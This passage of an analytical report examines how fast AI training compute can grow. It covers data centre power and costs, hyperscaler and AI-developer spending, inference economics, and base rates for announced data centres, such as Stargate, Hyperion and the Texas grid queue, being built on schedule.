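Larger data centres explain most of this growth. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has risen 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, with a range of 2.3 to 5.1 when errors are simulated. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so more efficient chips account for the remaining growth of about 1.4-fold a year. Runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year, and multiplying this by 3.3 gives total growth of 4.6-fold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, growth falls to 3.3-fold. It could also fall to the longer-term rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which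 found that the performance of the leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year, from 1.6 times as many chips that were each 1.6 times as fast.

The table counts from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

| Growth a year | Years per step | 10 times Grok 4 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 | December 2026 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | March 2027 | November 2028 | July 2030 |
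| 3.3-fold | 1.9 | June 2027 | May 2029 | April 2031 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | January 2028 | July 2030 | January 2033 |

The planned sites fit the first three rows best. Colossus 2 can already support the first step, and if Hyperion opens on time, it could finish a nine-month run of the second size in late 2028. The third step is much less certain, because meeting the dates in the top two rows would take at least 19 GW for a single run, and published trends suggest about 10 GW in 2030.

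RL compute can grow faster than total compute for a while if pre-training compute stays constant. If the two start with equal shares, the first tenfold increase in RL compute requires only 5.5 times the total compute, which takes 1.2 years at fourfold annual growth. The next tenfold increase takes 1.6 years, nearly as long as total compute takes to grow tenfold.

### Five years of the world's electricity

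Ord concluded that a million-fold increase in RL compute, starting from Grok 4's training, would use five years of the world's electricity. Epoch AI later estimated that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours. A million times that is 310,000 terawatt-hours, or nearly ten years of world demand at the 2025 level. Stanford's estimate of Grok 4's emissions, as AlgeriaTech reports it, is slightly less than half of Epoch AI's. If emissions per unit of electricity are the same, Stanford's estimate implies about 4.7 years, close to Ord's figure.

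Both results are based on 2025 chip efficiency. A million-fold increase takes ten years at fourfold annual growth. If efficiency kept improving 1.4-fold a year over that time, each FLOP would need about a thirtieth to a fortieth of the electricity, but the run would still use about a quarter of the world's annual supply.

The comparison is far more sensitive to the exchange rate between RL and pre-training. With Jacob's exponents of 1.5 to 2 instead of Ord's 3, a GPT-sized jump takes only 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL. If chips don't improve, a thousand Grok 4 runs would use 310 TWh, which is about 1% of a year's world electricity and less than data centres used in 2025. Ten thousand runs would use about 10% of a year's world electricity. If Ord's exponent is right, electricity rules out a GPT-sized jump from RL alone, but at the lower end of Jacob's range it would only delay the jump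 until around 2030 or a few years after.

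## Who pays for larger training runs

A gigawatt of AI capacity costs roughly $35–50 billion to build and $13–14 billion a year to rent. At those prices, a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's costs about $4 billion in chip time, which the leading developers can pay from their present revenue. A run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's would cost more than the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

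### The price of a gigawatt

Epoch AI puts the typical construction cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including buildings, cooling and land. 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein gave a range of $34.6–39.5 billion in October 2026. Data centers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips are at the high end of that range, and those with OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, are at the low end.

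The two estimates are hard to compare because they include different equipment in each gigawatt. Epoch AI counts only the servers' power. Bernstein's June estimate covered the whole site, where the racks of chips draw about 78% of the power, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. If the October estimate uses the same share, a Vera Rubin site costs about $51 billion per gigawatt of racks.

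Price estimates also changed a good deal during 2026. Bernstein's June figure for Vera Rubin was $47.3 billion, and the firm lowered it mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory prices and storage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June that a gigawatt cost $50–60 billion and would soon cost $80–100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026). By October he quoted $50 billion, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reports. Bernstein's and Epoch AI's figures are the better guide because Huang sells the most expensive part of a data center.

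Comparing construction with rent requires spreading the building cost over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that owning a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. That figure rises to $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Epoch AI's assumptions imply an electricity bill of only about $0.6 billion a year.

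Renting capacity costs more than owning it because the owner takes a profit. SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft supplies capacity to OpenAI at about $14 billion per gigawatt a year. OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts, according to DIGITIMES, which is $13.3 billion per gigawatt. A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), interprets a contract for Google's chips as about $10 billion per gigawatt a year, but that figure is based on the power of the whole site.

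### The next steps in dollars

The table multiplies the power each step would need by $44 billion per gigawatt for construction and $13.5 billion per gigawatt for a year's rent. This assumes that a gigawatt of 2028 chips will cost the same as a gigawatt does now.

| Size of run | Power for 100 days | Cost to build | Cost to rent for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times Grok 4 | 1 GW (GB200 chips) | $44 billion | $3.7 billion |
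| 100 times | 5 GW (2028 chips) | $220 billion | $18 billion |
| 1,000 times | 50 GW (2028 chips) | $2.2 trillion | $185 billion |

These costs are based on chips running at 30% of peak speed throughout. If half of the computation is RL and runs at 12.5% of peak speed, the run needs 1.7 times as much chip time, and the rents rise to about $6 billion, $31 billion and $315 billion.

The developer also has to pay for the research behind the run. OpenAI spent 9.6% of its 2024 research budget on final runs. At that share, an $18 billion run would need a research budget of about $190 billion. Raising the share to 40% would reduce the budget to about $46 billion, but would leave much less for experiments.

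Renting chips for a 100-day training run costs less than building a site because the run uses less than 5% of a chip's life, if the chip lasts six years. The owner of a five-gigawatt site has to recover the rest of the cost, so it will build only if it expects other work, mostly serving customers, to fill the site for years afterwards. A large training run therefore depends on demand for AI services even when the developer can afford the run itself.

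### The money available

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta own much of the capacity that AI developers use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with cash flows from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which repeats reporting by the Financial Times. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and capital spending.

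| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Latest annual plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

The plans add up to $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald counts them all as 2026 spending, but Microsoft's planned $170 billion is for the financial year ending in June 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. The total also includes spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

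All the available guidance for 2027 is for higher spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. 聯合新聞網 puts Alphabet's figure above $300 billion, though Alphabet's finance chief has not given a number. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies will spend $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than their operating cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

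Borrowing already covers part of the cost. LaC News24 reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. That is about two-fifths of the four companies' capital spending over the same period, although the total includes Oracle's bonds and companies also borrow for other purposes. Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027.

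Some obligations appear in capital spending only later, if at all. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from the partnerships that own them. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not begun.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity. At the average annual rate, the Oracle contract alone would cost OpenAI about $240 billion from 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which cites Reuters' account of Anthropic's stock market filing. Anthropic made most of these commitments very recently. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports almost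 the same amount in contracts signed within a year.

The revenue figures are less certain than the spending figures. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September 2026. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* gives $9 billion for the end of 2025 and more than $30 billion by the spring, so Anthropic has grown very fast even if the latest figure is somewhat too high. These annualized figures extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. They don't subtract the cost of serving customers, and they can fall as quickly as they rose.

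With these revenues, either company could pay for a run ten times the size of Grok 4's. A run a hundred times the size would cost a quarter to half of a year's revenue, not counting research or serving costs. A company could fund that if its investors expected further growth, but would find it difficult to do so from its income alone.

### Paying once and paying at every use

A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over everyone who uses the model. If 100 million people subscribe, an $18 billion run costs $180 per subscriber, or nine months of payments at $20 a month. With 200 million subscribers, the cost falls to $90 each. The developer can't spread the cost of longer thinking this way, because it recurs with every answer.

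Ord argues that the cost of more inference will stop compute growth from paying for itself. He starts from a consumer with a $20 monthly subscription, which he rounds up to about $1 a day. He equates a GPT-sized jump with 1,000 times more inference, so if prices rose in proportion, the same person would pay $1,000 a day. Ord thinks $10 a day is about the most that ordinary users would accept in the near future. That is $3,650 a year, more than most people pay for a phone and a computer together. He allows for $30 a day if AI becomes as important to a household as a car, but only if people also use it much more.

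A consumer service can absorb one tenfold increase in thinking per question, perhaps slightly more. After that, Ord expects inference per question to grow only as fast as its cost falls. He is less sure about businesses, since a company might pay 100 times as much for better code, but he doubts that many will. In his view, earlier growth paid for itself because developers kept finding new users and existing customers kept asking more questions, but neither helps when each answer costs more.

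A participant in the same discussion replied that RL also lets models complete longer tasks, which customers will pay more for. Fable 5.2 costs an average of $26.54 per benchmark task. That is more than a month's subscription, so no consumer service could include many such tasks. But a company that pays a specialist $100 an hour recovers the cost if the task saves 16 minutes of the specialist's time.

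This reply is strongest for software, where customers already hand over work that takes hours. It hardly applies to people who want slightly better answers to the same everyday questions. Ord's argument may therefore be right about consumers, even if growth in business use is enough to pay for further training.

### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

High prices at launch may also not last. Epoch AI estimates "very roughly" that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In its example, which uses the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds about the same range using a large dataset of benchmark running costs.

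Ord himself assumes a fall of about 3.2 times a year, so he and Epoch AI differ mainly on its speed. The table shows how long his $1,000-a-day service would take to become affordable.

| Annual fall in cost | Years until it costs $10 a day | Years until it costs $1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times (Ord) | 4 | 6 |
| 5 times | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 times | 2 | 3 |

At Epoch AI's rates, consumers would get a GPT-sized improvement through longer thinking every three to four years without paying more, compared with every six years at Ord's rate.

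The faster rates may not apply to ordinary use. Part of the saving comes from small models that imitate larger ones, and the small models' benchmark scores tend to overstate their usefulness. Epoch AI adds that below some size a model may be unable to act as a capable general agent. Developers also have to build the larger model before they can train a small one to imitate it.

Customers who always want the best model may pay more each year, even as the price of a given capability falls. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has only been possible with more costly models. Hardware prices can rise too. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, relays reports in August that Nvidia's systems were becoming about 17% more expensive, which would add at least $5 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. On the same day, OpenAI claimed that its GPT-5.6 models cut the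 cost of completing a programming task by 82%. That would far outweigh a 17% increase in hardware costs, but it is a developer's claim about one benchmark.

Meta's Muse model is a test of whether such savings reach a real service. Meta told investors that the model is very compute-intensive to run and that it expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If Meta succeeds, the service could become profitable at prices consumers already pay.

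### Customers and training compete for the same chips

A developer can use its chips to serve customers or train models, and serving brings in money immediately. Huang claims that a gigawatt can generate about $40 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, using a gigawatt for 100 days of training means giving up about $11 billion in sales, three times the rent. Huang sells chips, and his figure is probably too high for most operators, but when customers are waiting for capacity, the lost sales can easily exceed the cost of the chips.

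Anthropic faced this choice in 2026. It had planned for roughly tenfold growth, but early in the year its revenue and usage were growing at an 80-fold pace. It rented all 300 megawatts of Colossus 1 and used the capacity mainly to raise usage limits for paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The site was poorly suited to training because it mixed different types of chip, so Anthropic gave up less training than the size of the deal suggests.

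Suppose a company has two gigawatts of data-centre capacity and divides it equally between customers and research. It then adds another two gigawatts and gives three-quarters of the addition to customers. Total capacity has doubled, but research capacity has grown only from 1 to 1.5 gigawatts. RL is one part of research and may grow more slowly still. A forecast that assumes RL compute will grow in line with a company's data centres is too high whenever customer demand grows faster than total capacity.

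Training competes with serving customers for chips, but the competition is less severe for RL than for pre-training, because serving chips can generate rollouts when demand is low. A fall in demand could help RL for a time by leaving more chips idle, although it would also reduce the money for new ones. A developer can't neglect training for long, since customers can move to a rival with a better model.

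Cloud companies have a similar choice. SemiAnalysis notes that Microsoft can sell access to OpenAI's models without paying to train them, and could earn more from a megawatt of computing capacity that way than by renting it to OpenAI. If Microsoft rents less capacity to OpenAI, OpenAI will have to find more of its training compute elsewhere, probably at a higher price.

### If spending stops growing

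Better chips would allow some growth even on a constant budget. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. The time for a tenfold step is then

log(10) ÷ log(1.49) ≈ 5.8 years

compared with 1.4 to 1.7 years at the recent growth of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, which gives between 4.5 and 7.5 years.

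Growth varied widely around the average. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer on a constant budget might therefore see little growth in compute for two years and a large jump the year after. The data end in 2025, before the price increases of 2026, and cover the peak speeds and prices of the chips alone. RL usually runs far below peak speed, so its costs could fall faster or more slowly than the trend.

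The 5.8 years apply to a developer whose annual rental bill stays constant, if rents follow chip prices. The world's stock of chips would grow faster at first, because old chips would keep working alongside the new ones. If annual purchases of computing power have been growing 3.3-fold and spending then stays constant, the stock grows tenfold in about four years, assuming nobody retires any chips. A developer could share in that growth only if it took a larger part of the total or if rents fell faster than chip prices.

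Compute could grow more slowly over the next few years than over the last few, even with record spending. If the four companies' capital spending rises from about $730 billion to between $1,000 billion and $1,163 billion in 2027, it grows by 37–59%. Combined with a 49% improvement in chips, that would roughly double the computing power they buy, or slightly more. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about three years.

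### Whether investment will hold

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan", and expects the company's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft spent less than it forecast last quarter because suppliers delivered capacity late, while revenue from its Azure cloud service rose 48%. These results support the view that supply still limits the industry more than demand. Arnold (2026) of BloombergNEF finds that construction has continued at full speed despite talk of a bubble, and that the 14 largest listed operators are spending close to $750 billion this year.

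Investors have become more cautious. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua. Their combined free cash flow over the past year was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Smaller companies that rent out chips are under more pressure. The yield on bonds from one of them, CoreWeave, approached 15% in October. A company that borrowed the full cost of a $44 billion site at that rate would pay $6.6 billion a year in interest, about half the rent it could charge for the site.

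One reason to expect overbuilding is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is roughly $200 billion of extra output a year, less than a third of what the four companies plan to invest in one year. But he based the estimate on studies of early language models, before coding agents brought Anthropic most of its growth. It also covers only the United States, while the companies sell worldwide.

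The investment needs much more revenue even if he is too pessimistic. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $730 billion would build at most about 17 gigawatts, which would rent for about $220 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion, and each year of building at this pace adds a similar amount of rent. Cloud companies can also earn money by using the capacity for their own products, so the two developers don't have to cover all of the rent. Still, AI revenue has to keep growing very quickly for several years, and *Slowdown After 2028* argues that investors probably won't pay for much larger systems without that growth.

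Some of the current spending is weak evidence of demand because suppliers help finance it. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's planned $95 billion sale of securities. If sales of AI services disappoint, the chipmakers could lose both their orders and the money they have put at risk.

Contracts also protect the builders less than their headline values suggest. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is worth up to $84.5 billion, but Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, and its needs or finances could change well before the agreement ends. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would still own the chips and would have to find another customer. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres in 2027, more than three times its 2026 budget.

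## How often large data centres are built as announced

A forecast that relies on Hyperion or Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028 has to allow for the chance that they open late, smaller than planned, or not at all. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. For large data centres, that share ranges from about 14% to 85%, depending on which cases count as comparable. The gigawatt campuses that were already partly running a year ago have mostly delivered what was planned, a few months late. Most of the pending requests for grid connections in Texas will probably never lead to anything being built.

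### Comparison classes and stages

The comparison class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. A narrow class closely resembles the case being forecast but contains few examples. For instance, fewer than ten AI campuses have come near a gigawatt. A wide class, such as all requests to connect American power plants to the grid, contains thousands of examples, but they differ from an AI campus in ways that may matter. No rule determines which class to use, so it helps to try several and find out why their base rates differ.

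A rate also needs a starting stage and a finishing stage:

- **Announced:** a company has named a site and a size, often before it has permits.
- **Power contracted:** a utility or the builder of an on-site plant has agreed to supply the electricity.
- **Under construction:** foundations or later work are visible.
- **Partly running:** at least one building has working chips.
- **At full capacity:** every planned building is in service.

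Public statements often do not make clear which stage of construction a data centre has reached. DataCenterNews US's *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) describes Amazon's New Carlisle campus as "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were running.

Power figures cause similar confusion because some cover the whole site, including cooling, while others cover only the computing hardware (IT power). Site power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so a press release can call a campus with 800 megawatts (MW) of IT power a gigawatt campus.

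### The gigawatt campuses

The table compares the companies' plans with Epoch AI's count of IT power at the end of November 2026. Colossus 2 again ranks first in that count.

| Campus | Announced | Plan | Running (IT power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | April 2024 | 2.2 GW in 30 buildings | 1,037 MW in 18 buildings |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | January 2025 | 1.2 GW of site power in 8 buildings | 824 MW |
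| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | March 2025 | 1 GW of site power within 12 months of starting | 1,246 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | July 2025 | 1 GW in 2026 | 676 MW |
| Hyperion (Meta) | July 2025 | 2 GW by 2030, later 5 GW | None |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | September 2025 | Opening in early 2026 | 369 MW |

Some of these counts are less certain than they look. Oracle confirmed 618 MW at Abilene on 10 September, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* adds the last two buildings from 1 November, an estimate based on how long earlier buildings took. Satellite images can also mislead. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the site's power at 0.6 GW. Five days later, a post by Oracle implied that only about half of that was running, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

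Epoch AI's forecasts from November 2025 are a fairer test of whether data centres are built on time. Epoch forecast the month in which each of five campuses, all already partly running, would pass 1 GW of site power. The later counts are of IT power, so in the results below they are multiplied by the usual factor of 1.3 to estimate site power.

| Campus | Forecast | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
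| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | By June 2026 | Up to 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Finished in June at about 0.83 GW | Fell short |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Projected for April 2027 | 11 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) | 4 months |

None of the five met its date, but their combined capacity came much closer to the forecasts. If every forecast had held, the five would have had at least 5 GW at the end of July. They had about 4.3 GW, or 85% of that, and passed 5 GW around the start of November. By then New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had grown well beyond a gigawatt, which made up for the shortfall at the others.

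Meta's Prometheus data centre is late because of its power supply. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes rows of weatherproof equipment tents that looked complete months before they could run, because the gas plants beside them were unfinished. In August, an infrared drone video showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six tents in one group, while the adjoining plant was running at 69% of its rated capacity. The last six tents may have to wait until mid-2028 for a third plant.

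Building permits for the third and fourth buildings at Abilene listed a completion date of March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings started up in late May, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports that they were still offline in June, citing the builder, Crusoe. Either way, they were two or three months late.

It is too early to tell whether the largest projects will be built as announced. Microsoft opened the first building at Fairwater Wisconsin in April 2026, roughly as promised. But Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts completion of the full campus in May 2028, eight months later than it did a year ago, because Microsoft redesigned most of the site. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* still puts Hyperion's first phase in January 2028, with 1,632 MW of IT power. With cooling, that would be about the 2 GW Meta promised,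 two years early. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes an expansion to 5 GW of IT capacity, but as of September Epoch AI had found no concrete evidence of 5 GW being built at that site alone.

Stargate consists of seven American sites with more than 9 GW of planned site power in total. Almost two years after the project's launch, only Abilene, with about an eighth of that power, is running. Most of the other sites aren't due until late 2028, so the unfinished share isn't a failure rate. But according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*, the partners have halted plans in Britain and Norway, and Oracle has moved several OpenAI deliveries from 2027 to 2028.

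Anthropic announced a $50 billion data centre programme in November 2025, with the first sites due in 2026 (The Real Deal, *Anthropic lines up $50B data center spree as AI land rush accelerates*, 2025). Its Lake Mariner site in New York state, which is probably part of the programme, grew from 42 to 210 MW in October (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*). If the site is part of the programme, Anthropic met the promised date, but with only a small part of the planned capacity.

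A projection can shrink even without construction problems. In October, according to the same log, Epoch AI cut the computing capacity it expects at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from about 3.7 million H100-equivalents to about 2.3 million, because it now assumes that many of the chips there will be an older model.

### Surveys of the wider pipeline

Ordinary large projects have a weaker record than the named campuses. The research firm Sightline Climate tracked 777 data centres above 50 MW that developers had announced since January 2024. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. Sightline expected 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 to be delayed.

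That forecast may even have been too optimistic. Developers had planned at least 16 GW for 2026, but only 5 GW was under construction when Sightline published its report in February. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so most of the other 11 GW could open on time only if work was further along than outsiders could see. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same 16 GW and 5 GW figures, and the same count of 777 projects, to a firm called Currence, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent findings. Patrizio adds that developers had quietly moved the dates of another 10% of projects due in 2025, which would mean that only about 64% kept to the original schedule.

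SemiAnalysis objects that Sightline's list is skewed towards large, publicly announced projects from inexperienced developers, and that almost all the capacity flagged as late had not begun construction, so a careful analyst would never have expected it in 2026. This is a reasonable criticism of the headline that half of all data centres are late, and Sightline itself finds the longest delays among smaller and newer companies. But QTS, an experienced builder that built Fairwater Atlanta for Microsoft, has also run late. It had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and about a quarter of that was still under construction after its deadline at the end of 2025.

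A satellite survey by the analytics company SynMax avoids part of the problem because it covers building sites instead of announcements. It found that about 40% of American sites due in 2026 risked slipping by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Companies involved deny that they are behind schedule. The five campuses in Epoch AI's forecast suggest that a three-month slip is not unusual.

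Cancellations were rare at first but more common by autumn. Sightline had counted only nine by February 2026, about 1% of the projects it tracked, though many of the tracked projects were too new to have failed yet. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would be about 1.5 GW. It could be more than 4 GW if the announced sums leave out the chips, as they often do when the developer only puts up the buildings.

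Local opposition stops some announced projects. Residents of one Michigan township fought a proposed $1 billion data centre over its water use, its effect on the grid and the secrecy around it, until the developers withdrew their application in December 2025. The township then suspended new proposals for six months. By early 2026, similar moratoriums had been proposed in at least ten states. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang calls community resistance "now a true material driver of attrition". Opposition mostly stops projects before construction, so it lowers the completion rate for announced projects far more than for campuses that already have buildings and power.

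### The Texas queue and the freeze

Requests for power can far exceed what will be built, as in Texas. In August 2026, large users were asking ERCOT, the state's grid operator, for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid is 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

Many requests are speculative, and some are duplicates. A developer that wants one 500 MW data centre may apply at four locations, adding 2 GW to the queue, and keep whichever gets power first. Even if it builds the data centre as planned, only 25% of its requests are completed. The completion rate per request can therefore be far below the rate per intended project.

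Holding a place in a grid-connection study costs little compared with building a data centre. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large users had to provide security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero. For a gigawatt campus, that is $50 million, about a thousandth of the cost of building it. Under draft rules, a project that withdraws would lose 80% of the security left after it has paid the utility's costs, which would make speculation somewhat riskier.

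On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection and stopped new connections until the audit was complete, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT postponed Batch Zero and stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 MW or more. In September, Abbott suspended environmental permits for them.

ERCOT continued to sort the queue during the freeze. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the provisional result:

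| ERCOT's provisional group | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The three groups add up to 496.5 GW, which doesn't exactly match the August total. The top tier makes up about 13% of the requested power, which is still almost three-quarters of the state's record demand. Projects in this tier have only been given a better place in a study, so some of them will fail too.

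Environmental permits resumed in mid-November, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase. The freeze on grid connections still appeared to be in force on 28 November. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws. She takes office in January, so the freeze could last well into 2027.

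How much the Texas order harms the leading AI developers depends on how each site gets its power. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order may not cover sites that run entirely on their own generators. OpenAI's second Texas campus, in Shackelford County, is due to use on-site gas. The Abilene campus uses both gas and the grid, so there is some doubt about the two buildings there that Epoch AI assumes started up in November.

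### Power plants, megaprojects and past booms

Power plants that have applied to connect to American grids offer forecasters a longer record. The 2024 edition of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* tracked requests made from 2000 to 2018 and found that 19% of the projects and 14% of the capacity had entered service by the end of 2023. Most of these projects were wind, solar and gas plants. A wind farm earns far less per megawatt than an AI campus, so its developer gives up sooner when the cost of a connection rises. But developers in both queues have an incentive to file early and often, and 14% is a reasonable first guess for a data centre that exists only as a connection request.

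Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher who studies large projects, measures something else: how far projects overrun after someone has decided to build them. His database covers more than 16,000 projects. In *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book with Dan Gardner, he reports that only 8.5% finished both on budget and on time. His average cost overruns vary greatly by type:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share with an overrun above 50% |
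|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 16% | 14% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

The information technology row is probably a poor match for a data centre, despite its name. It mainly covers software and computer systems, which can fail because nobody agreed on what they should do, while a data centre is closer to a warehouse attached to a power station. The row's worst cases are also extreme, with an average overrun of 447% among the 18% of projects that exceed their budget by more than half.

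Flyvbjerg attributes solar power's good record to repetition, since a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels and the crew gets better at installing them. Building an AI campus is also partly repetitive. Abilene has eight nearly identical buildings, and Amazon planned 30 at New Carlisle. The on-site gas plants are less repetitive, and at Prometheus they were the part that ran late.

Past booms show that infrastructure can be built and still lose money for investors. In the 1840s, the British Parliament authorised thousands of miles of railway in a few years. Companies built roughly two-thirds of it, but railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. American telecoms companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre in the late 1990s. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, when by most estimates only a few per cent of the fibre was in use.

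A boom of this kind would harm RL less than one might expect, because AI developers could rent cheap chips after a crash, just as the fibre laid by bankrupt companies later carried cheap internet traffic. But fibre remains useful for decades, whereas a chip loses most of its value within several years. A crash would therefore leave a brief surplus of chips, followed by a shortage if nobody paid for replacements.

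### A forecast for ten announced gigawatts

A forecaster can combine the stages by giving each its own rate. Suppose companies have announced 10 GW for a given year, of which 3 GW is under construction, 4 GW has contracted power and 3 GW is only announced. The first set of rates below is invented for illustration, and the second uses measured rates where they exist.

| Stage | Capacity | Illustrative rate | Expected | Measured rate | Expected |
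|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 3 GW | 90% | 2.7 GW | 85% | 2.6 GW |
| Power contracted | 4 GW | 60% | 2.4 GW | None found (60% kept) | 2.4 GW |
| Only announced | 3 GW | 20% | 0.6 GW | 14% | 0.4 GW |
| Total | 10 GW | | 5.7 GW | | 5.4 GW |

The five campuses had 85% of their 5 GW capacity on the forecast date and all of it about three months later, so 85% is too low as an estimate of what eventually opens. But it may be too high for a site with only foundations, because the five campuses were already partly running. The 14% is the final outcome for power plants after at least five years. Adding the two together is crude, but the total barely depends on either.

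The middle row matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Its 60% is plausible, since Sightline's figures for 2025 suggest that about 64% of projects kept their dates, but those figures cover projects at several stages. The measured total would fall to 4.6 GW at 40% and rise to 6.2 GW at 80%.

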